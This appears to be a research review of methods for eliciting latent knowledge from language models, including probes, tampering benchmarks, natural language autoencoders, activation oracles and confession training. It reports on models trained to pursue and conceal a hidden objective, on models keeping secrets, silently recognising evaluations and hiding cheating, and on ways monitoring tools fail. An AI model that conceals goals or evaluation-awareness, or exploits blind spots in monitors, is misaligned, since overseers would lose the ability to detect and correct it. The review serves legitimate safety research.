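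Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. On Alice's questions, the model's output matches the truth, so a probe could fit the labels by finding either one. The same ambiguity exists between the direct translator and the human simulator.

In the models' middle layers, the probes mostly predicted the correct answer, but in later layers, closer to the output, they sometimes predicted what the model would say instead.

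Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by its *AUROC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On Bob's hard questions, the best method scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's labels and 0.87 for one trained on correct labels for Alice's questions. It recovered about 75% of the gap between those two probes. When the test questions weren't harder than the training questions, it recovered 89%.

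They also trained a detector to recognise internal activity unlike that on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.95, although its training included no examples of Bob's. Such a detector could warn people not to trust an answer even if it couldn't identify the right one.

This is good evidence that a network can represent the truth in a readable form while giving false answers. It doesn't show that supervised training makes the answers honest, since the models gave Bob's false answers as they were trained to. The models also needed to track the truth to answer correctly whenever Alice's name appeared. A model trained only on mistaken answers might not keep the truth so accessible.

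### A diamond vault made of code

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the SmartVault into short computer programs. In each program, a vault starts with a diamond in it, and a protector and a robber then carry out several actions. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". All three can be wrong. For example, someone might add an equally hard rock and alter the vault to report a diamond's shine and description before the robber takes the diamond.

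The training data included 5,000 *trusted* programs, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 *untrusted* ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all the measurements indicated that the diamond was there when it was gone. In another 40%, they all correctly indicated that it was there. The training methods had to tell these two groups apart with access to the measurements but not to the truth.

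Roger and colleagues made three more datasets with the same structure. One contains stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit and may try to deceive its auditor. Another concerns rules for editing text, and the third contains programs that may pass their tests without being correct.

The baseline strategy is to train only on trusted cases. On the stories, probes trained this way did worse than guessing because the natural way to generalize from the easy cases to the hard ones was wrong. The probes tended to score cases of successful deception above cases of real profit.

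The best method for the stories used failed attempts at tampering. When some measurements indicate success and others don't, someone may have tampered with only some of them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise these cases, then used it to look for similar signs of tampering where all the measurements agreed. This probe was still far from perfect, but one trained on the true labels was almost perfect, so the information was present in the model.

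For the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the truth. One found the direction in the model's internal activity that predicted the measurements, removed it, and then looked for what still separated the good trusted cases from the bad ones. For the programs with tests, no method came close to a probe trained on the truth, and even that probe performed poorly, so the model may not have known which programs were wrong.

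### Training without labels

If human labels teach a model to copy human mistakes, trainers could try using no labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training data. Their method starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or changes one label at a time. It searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. The score for a set of labels is

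*α* × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *P*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the label for example *x*<sub>*i*</sub> and *α* sets how much predictability counts. One kind of contradiction would be to label two different answers to the same mathematical problem as correct.

With versions of Llama 3, the method worked about as well as training on correct labels, both for judging mathematical solutions and for answering TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. TruthfulQA is a useful test because a model that repeated popular beliefs would do badly on it. But the correct answers are easy to look up, so a model would still do well if it repeated expert opinion.

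In another test, Wen and colleagues gave a model two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. They could score the answers because the bloggers had reported their own gender. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time. The model reached 80% when trained on its own labels, the same as when trained on correct ones, while training on the annotators' labels didn't bring out its full ability. This is good evidence that a model can answer questions its labellers can't, although other people might have found better clues than these five did.

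Wen and colleagues also trained a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model built without human labels. On average, it scored as well as a version trained with human labels, with better scores in chat and safety but worse ones in mathematics and coding. But the scores came from another reward model, so they measure how well the chatbot met that model's standard, not whether it was honest.

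The method can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. Another concept may also stand out more than the truth, which is a more serious problem for ELK. Suppose a model can predict each of 100 labels with 90% confidence if they match the truth, and with 95% confidence if they match what people believe. With natural logarithms and *α* at 1, the true labels score about −10.5 and the labels that match human beliefs score about −5.1. If neither set contains contradictions, the method selects the human beliefs because they score higher.

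### When something stands out more than the truth

Canavan and colleagues tested this problem in February 2026. They used Llama 3.1 with several prompting methods and probes, some that needed no labels and one trained on an easy task. In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of them at random. The character's agreement was the most distracting feature, lowering accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

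They also asked whether political claims from a fact-checking website were true. Nearly every method gave answers that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. The model was fairly small and may not have known whether many of the claims were true. But ignorance alone would make the answers unreliable without making them track political leaning.

The methods were also poor at recognising questions without a right answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematical problems with political opinions, the methods gave the opinions scores nearly as confident as those for the mathematics. Combining several probes, or combining unlabelled data with easy labelled examples, helped in some tests but not reliably.

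The easy-to-hard probe did best at detecting malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. It had learned only from statements about which of two numbers was larger. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the larger version of Llama 3.1, where no other method exceeded 0.75, but only 0.67 with the smaller version.

These results limit the earlier findings more than they overturn them. The easy questions Hase and colleagues used were much more similar to the hard ones than number comparisons are. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so the finding that students usually outperform their supervisors but fall short of models trained on correct labels still stands. It no longer seems safe to assume that a method that works on a clean benchmark will also find the truth in messier data. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and it isn't clear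 how much of this applies to the strongest current models.

### Why questions people can check are weak evidence

None of these experiments fully reproduces the situation that ELK is about.

| Experiment | Did the model know the answer? | Did the training labels favour truth over belief? | Were the test questions beyond people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Often, since a few easy examples were enough | No, because both fit the easy labels | No, only harder than the labelled questions |
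| Burns and colleagues | Often, as training on correct labels showed | No, they favoured the supervisor's beliefs | No, only beyond the small supervisor |
| Mallen and colleagues | Yes, since it answered correctly for Alice | No, the probes' labels fit both the truth and the model's output | No, only harder than the probes' training questions |
| Roger and colleagues | Yes for the vault and stories, doubtful for tested programs | No, the trusted cases fit both the truth and the measurements | No, the researchers had labels to score them |
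| Wen and colleagues | Yes, as training on correct labels showed | There were no outside labels | Mostly not, but the blog test was hard for the annotators |
| Canavan and colleagues | Often for mathematics, less clear for political claims | No, most methods used no labels | No, the datasets included the answers |

Researchers need the answers to mark a test, so a model that says what the best-informed people believe will do as well as an honest one. Suppose that, before a test, a model is equally likely to be telling the truth, imitating its labellers or repeating what experts believe. The test is too hard for the labellers but not for experts, so the model has a 90% chance of doing well if it is honest or repeats experts, and a 10% chance if it imitates labellers. If it does well, the chance that it imitates labellers falls to about 5%, but the other two possibilities remain equally likely,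 at about 47% each.

If the reporter does well, the probability that it is honest rises from 33% to 47%, and the probability that it imitates its labellers falls to 5%. But the probability that it repeats expert belief also rises to 47%, so the test doesn't help distinguish an honest reporter from one that repeats expert belief.

Testing on more questions of the same kind doesn't solve this. If a model answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such questions is below 0.3%. But that figure applies only to the pool the questions came from, which doesn't include questions nobody can answer.

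*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives three conditions for success on checkable tasks to carry over to the tasks that matter. Performance on the checkable tasks must reliably predict performance on the tasks that matter, it must still do so once the model is in use, and the model must continue to perform well on the checkable tasks. The experiments support these conditions for moderate increases in difficulty, but the lower scores with third-grade examples show that a larger increase can reduce performance.

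A good reply to this criticism is that these are the best tests available and have often gone well. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) proposes experiments on tasks that specialists can do but unaided non-specialists and current AI systems can't. Researchers can then use the specialists' answers to check whether the non-specialists got reliable help from the AI. In a first trial, people who talked to an unreliable chatbot answered questions substantially better than either they or the chatbot could alone.

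The good results are also evidence against the most pessimistic view, that training nearly always produces a close imitation of the labeller. If that were true, students wouldn't regularly outperform their supervisors, and larger students wouldn't copy fewer mistakes. A model that honestly reports what it knows and one that repeats expert belief would fit the results equally well, but someone who expects a model to repeat expert belief still has to explain why training on school-level labels would make it do so.

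Failures are easier to interpret than successes. If a method follows political leaning instead of truth when researchers can check it, they have little reason to trust it when they can't. Canavan and colleagues point out that such a failure could go unnoticed in real use until it caused serious harm, so trying to provoke failures in tests is more useful than showing another success on a standard benchmark.

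Tests can also use questions that people can't answer yet. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, whose position astronomers worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846, Johann Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. Researchers could ask a model about things no one can observe today and check its answers when a new instrument makes that possible. A reporter that repeats current beliefs would fail whenever the new observations contradicted them, but one that predicts future discoveries would still pass.

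## Can models be trained to describe their own internal states accurately?

Models can, to some extent, be trained to describe their own internal states accurately. Researchers have trained language models to describe another model's internal activity, and the descriptions sometimes reveal facts that the other model conceals or can't state when asked. But the descriptions also contain many false details, and none of the training methods directly rewards true descriptions of things nobody can check.

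The experiments in the previous section scored answers against known facts about the world. Researchers can also score answers against a model's internal activity, which they can record in full even when they can't check what it represents. Many entrants in the 2022 contest wanted a second AI to guess this activity from the reporter's answers, and in 2026 researchers built something very similar.

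### Rebuilding a model's activity from words

The *natural language autoencoder* of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consists of two language models that work on a third, called the target. The first, the *verbaliser*, receives an *activation*, which is the list of numbers that one layer of the target computes at one point in a text. It writes a few short passages about what the activation represents. The second, the *reconstructor*, reads only this description and tries to reproduce the original numbers. If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the reconstructor's output, then

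loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Each round of training goes as follows.

1. The target reads a text, and the training procedure records an activation.
2. The verbaliser writes several alternative descriptions of it.
3. The reconstructor turns each description back into an activation.
4. Supervised training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error.
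5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the verbaliser, with a higher reward for descriptions that led to a smaller error.

The fourth step can use supervised training because the correct output is recorded. Nobody knows the correct description, so the fifth step has to use reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that work. Reinforcement learning therefore determines most of what the descriptions contain.

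The verbaliser starts with supervised training, because it wrote nonsense without this first step. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic had the company's Claude Opus 4.5 model summarise many texts by imagining what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations.

They measure success by the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructor recovers. If guessing the average activation every time gives an error of 1, and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the share is 70%. This share was typically 30% to 40% after the initial supervised training, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 60% and 80%.

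This start matters for honesty because the verbaliser first learns to write what Claude would expect a model to be thinking, which is close to what a human simulator does. A penalty then keeps its writing similar to the starting version's. Training relies on the reconstruction error to replace these expectations with what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

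The design also differs from the question-and-answer bottleneck in that the target's own predictions never pass through the description and the target doesn't change during training. A false description therefore has no effect on the target. Adding a reporter to a finished model this way doesn't make that model's own answers more honest, but it avoids the loss of accuracy that a bottleneck would cause.

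Friedl and colleagues' broad claim is about training that depends only on an agent's behaviour, so it does not cover this method, whose reward depends on internal activity. But different descriptions can still earn the same reward, so a dishonest description may score as well as an honest one.

### Are the descriptions true or only useful as a code?

Because the loss rewards only reconstruction, the text became garbled in some early experiments without the supervised start, even as the reconstructions kept improving.

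Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the later versions by altering the descriptions before the reconstructor read them. They paraphrased the descriptions, changed the order of the points and translated the text into French. These changes would have made the reconstructor much less accurate if it had relied on particular phrasings, but its accuracy fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or cutting the text to two or three sentences reduced accuracy more, but those edits also remove information.

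These results are good evidence that the descriptions didn't rely on a code in their wording. They can't rule out a code in the content, because translating a description into French preserves its content, including any false statements.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also checked the descriptions against the texts that the target had read. A substantial share of the claims were false, and this share stayed about the same throughout training. Most errors were near misses. For example, a description of a text on Korean historical records mentioned a real chronicle that wasn't in the text. Claims were more reliable when they were about general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring activations.

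Deleting a single true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a single false one, so the loss does somewhat favor true claims. But the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in judging descriptions by how well the activation can be reconstructed from them. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the description is right about what the activation does.

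Training could favour a false detail. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the reward as −2 × (1 − *c*) when all activations have the same length. Here *c* is 1 if the original and rebuilt activations point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. Suppose that "a text about Korean history" gives a *c* of 0.84, while naming a king who isn't in the text gives 0.85 because the name conveys the period and subject more precisely. The rewards would be −0.32 and −0.30, so training would favour naming the king.

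Claims about the text can be checked, but it is much harder to say when a claim about the target's thinking is false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the target was reading a baking recipe. The description is probably wrong, but the target's computation could conceivably have involved dogs, so the post calls the description implausible rather than false.

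A stronger test is to edit a description and see whether the target's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had their target, Claude Opus 4.6, complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two activations to the target's activity. The target then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

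In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty, odd answers became much more common. They conclude that the descriptions had captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the internal state influenced the choice, but point out that it might be a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain kind of output rather than a belief. The edit would have had the same effect in any of these cases.

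### Can the descriptions reveal what a model does not say?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. Its training had included documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share. Further training had taught it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this. An AI investigator with access to the descriptions could discover why the model behaved oddly, even without seeing any of the model's training data.

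The texts used to train the autoencoder didn't mention the study either. But both of its parts began as copies of the altered model, so they had already learned about the study from that model's training documents. The verbaliser might have recalled some of this instead of reading it from the activations. The result also depended on the layer. An autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never connected them to reward models.

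The researchers also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised safety and capability tests as tests. They sampled 50 points from each response and counted the response if any of the descriptions mentioned being evaluated. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, more than 5% of responses met this criterion, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being evaluated in what it wrote. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%. The rate on tests tended to fall when the researchers made them more realistic, as expected if the descriptions reflect what the model suspects.

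However, nobody can observe the suspicion itself. Šekrst and Geld argue that the same results would appear if the model were only detecting that a prompt looked artificial.

Bazzani and Mossing tested Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on questions with known answers. They gave it blog posts, extracts from old books and essays in English, and asked for the blogger's age group, the period of the book or the essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the questions, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions brought out information that the model had but could not report when asked directly.

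This is one of the clearest demonstrations that training on reconstruction can elicit latent knowledge, but the knowledge was latent only for a small model. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, and the researchers already had the answers. Like the experiments on flawed labels, this result therefore can't show what would happen with questions that no one can answer.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that descriptions can get worse while reconstruction improves. All their scores rose sharply during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions became less useful for estimating the dates of books and identifying how the model had solved mathematical problems. They suggest that with more training, the verbaliser replaces information useful to an investigator with information more useful for rebuilding the activation.

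In 50 additional rounds meant to reduce false claims, another language model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it could refute. This made claims about the text considerably more accurate. Using the same feedback throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is hard to refute.

But the judge could check only what was in the text, so a verbaliser could become more reliable about the text while remaining just as unreliable about the diamond.

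### Learning from questions and answers

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses only supervised training. An *activation oracle* is a language model that receives a target model's activations and a question about them, such as "Is this statement true?" Training raises the probability that the oracle gives the labelled answer.

Their training data contained about a million examples with three kinds of label.

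- In 600,000 examples, the oracle had to supply the words that came before or after the activations. The labels came from the text.
- In 336,000, it had to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement was true or a film review was positive. The labels came from existing datasets.
- In 64,000, it had to answer questions about the instructions the target had received. The labels came from a dataset whose makers had written the instructions.

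People could find all of these answers without looking inside the target. The oracle therefore trains on no facts that exist only inside the target, and its success with such facts depends on how it generalises.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one set, each model gave hints about a secret word but refused to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. In another set, the model followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracle had never seen activations from a secret-keeping model, which makes these results impressive, although it still missed most of the secret words.

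They also trained models on the tastes and backgrounds of 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. Oracles for three openly available models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35%. The open models themselves answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly but were near chance on yes-or-no questions, so they may not have stored the facts in a form that was easy to read.

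The oracle had no training in expressing doubt, so it often answered when it was only guessing. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found that 49.4% of the released oracles' answers in one test were vague or generic. When they asked what answer the target was about to give to an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept suggesting 10 and 12, even for a problem whose answer was −8369.

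Their most revealing test compared identical phrases while varying the information the target had. They gave the target puzzles that were either complete or missing a vital fact, and selected 54 neutral phrases that occurred in its reasoning about both. The oracle gave the same verdict in both contexts for 53 of the 54 phrases. It never identified the missing information, and it flagged something as missing in 59% of the cases where nothing was.

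*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a later version of this work, identifies two ways an oracle can answer correctly without reading what the target knows. It can reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, or it can answer from its own knowledge. When the researchers asked about topics that Chinese models censor, an oracle that received no activations sometimes revealed more than one that did. A correct answer alone therefore doesn't show that an oracle has elicited the target's knowledge, but researchers can test for this by removing the activations.

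Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that some of the poor results understate what oracles can do. In a test of whether a target model was telling users what they wanted to hear, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it kept answering "No". But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, and its AUROC based on these probabilities was 0.83.

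They also improved the training data by having a language model split the target's written reasoning into two parts and write questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. With this and other changes, a combined score for avoiding invented or confused answers rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. But oracles trained for particular tasks matched simple probes and never clearly beat them.

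Asking the same question several times can filter out guesses. On the secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they took ten answers to each question and accepted one only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of questions had an accepted answer. Out of 1,000 questions, that would be about 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 correct and 534 wrong.

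Comparing repeated answers works because a model's answers vary when it is guessing but usually stay the same when it knows. A human simulator's mistakes also stay the same. It would wrongly say that the diamond was safe all ten times, so agreement between answers can't distinguish it from the direct translator.

### Labels from experiments on the model itself

Researchers can also get labels by changing something inside a model and measuring the effect. Karvonen and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Belinda Li and others trained models to explain their own computations, using labels that included the measured effects of replacing part of a model's internal activity. Li and colleagues found that models explained their own computations better than other models could, which suggests that a model has some access to its own workings that other models lack.

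People can produce such labels without understanding the model, and their beliefs about the world don't affect the labels. The labels therefore avoid the learnable errors that favour a human simulator, but they cover only questions that an experiment can answer, such as which internal component changes an output.

In one of the prompt experiments in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), the language model Gemma-3-27B explained a short function that returned whole numbers from 2 to 11. It wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in only 1 of 30 attempts. The names had misled the model, so the right answer to "Would your description change if the inputs had different names?" is "yes".

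The researchers turned thousands of experiments like this into yes-or-no questions. The answer was "yes" if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if the change was at most 15. After training on the measured answers, models became substantially better at predicting their own behaviour, including on prompts from a different source. Training them to explain the causes in their own words gave weaker and more mixed results, perhaps because the explanations they were trained on came from the AI investigator and were often partly wrong.

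They used the same questions to test tools that read activations. An AI predicted the effect of each edit from the conversation alone or with the help of an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations into recurring components. None of the tools improved its predictions. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. So a description can be right about what a model represents without explaining why the model acts as it does.

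This training doesn't necessarily teach a model to examine its own internal states. The model might learn to predict itself as an observer would, from general knowledge of how such models behave, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. Even perfect self-prediction wouldn't answer the central question of ELK. Researchers can test whether the reporter's answer would change if the camera were replaced, but that test can't establish whether the diamond is in the room.

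### Training models to admit misconduct

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published by OpenAI researchers in December 2025, describes a method for getting a model to report its own misconduct. After its main answer, the model writes a confession that states whether it followed its instructions. Reinforcement learning rewards the confession only for honesty, and this doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

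The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 in this way and tested it in situations that could lead it to cheat, disobey instructions or make things up. In its confessions, it often reported what it had done, even when its main answer hid this. Training made the confessions modestly more honest.

The reward depends on a judge's assessment of the confession, not directly on what the model knows. Suppose an answer judged honest earns 1 point, and the judge accepts every true confession but catches only 70% of false denials. A model that cheated then earns 1 point for confessing and, on average, 0.3 for denying it. If the judge can't detect a certain kind of cheating and believes every denial, both answers earn 1 point. Training then favours the honest confession only if telling the truth is easier for the model than making up a story. This is plausible for blatant cheating, which the model may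 have planned in detail, but less so for a subtle mistake.

Confessions also concern the model's own conduct. A model could report every instruction it broke and still answer questions about the vault as a human simulator would, without classifying those answers as misconduct.

### How useful would an unreliable description be?

The four methods reward different things, and none uses the truth about a hidden fact as its label.

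| Method | What training rewards | Where the labels come from | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | Text from which an activation can be rebuilt (mostly reinforcement learning) | Recorded activations, after a start on Claude's summaries | Rewording and editing descriptions, checking claims, looking for a planted objective |
| Activation oracle | The labelled answer (supervised training) | Texts, existing datasets and known instructions | Secrets planted in models, identical words with different internal states |
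| Self-prediction | The measured answer | Experiments that change the prompt | New experiments on the same model |
| Confession | A confession that a judge considers honest (reinforcement learning) | The judge's verdicts | Situations that tempt the model to misbehave |

Unreliable descriptions can still be worth reading, though. Suppose trainers attach a natural language autoencoder to the SmartVault's predictor, and its descriptions mention tampering in 60% of hidden thefts and 5% of all other cases. If 2,000 of 100,000 cases are hidden thefts, the descriptions will produce 1,200 correct alarms and 4,900 false ones. Only about one alarm in five is correct, but by inspecting all 6,100 flagged cases the trainers would find 1,200 thefts, compared with about 122 if they inspected the same number of cases at random.

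Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using descriptions as a source of hypotheses to confirm by other means. In one investigation, the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 kept replying in Russian to an English prompt because it had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

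But trainers can measure the 60% only on thefts they eventually discover. The descriptions might work well for tampering that people have words for and fail for an attack that uses unfamiliar physics. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model can't put some of its information into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to state the trigger, even if other methods could detect it. If the predictor represents some kinds of tampering but can't put them into words, a description that doesn't mention tampering is weak evidence that the diamond is safe.
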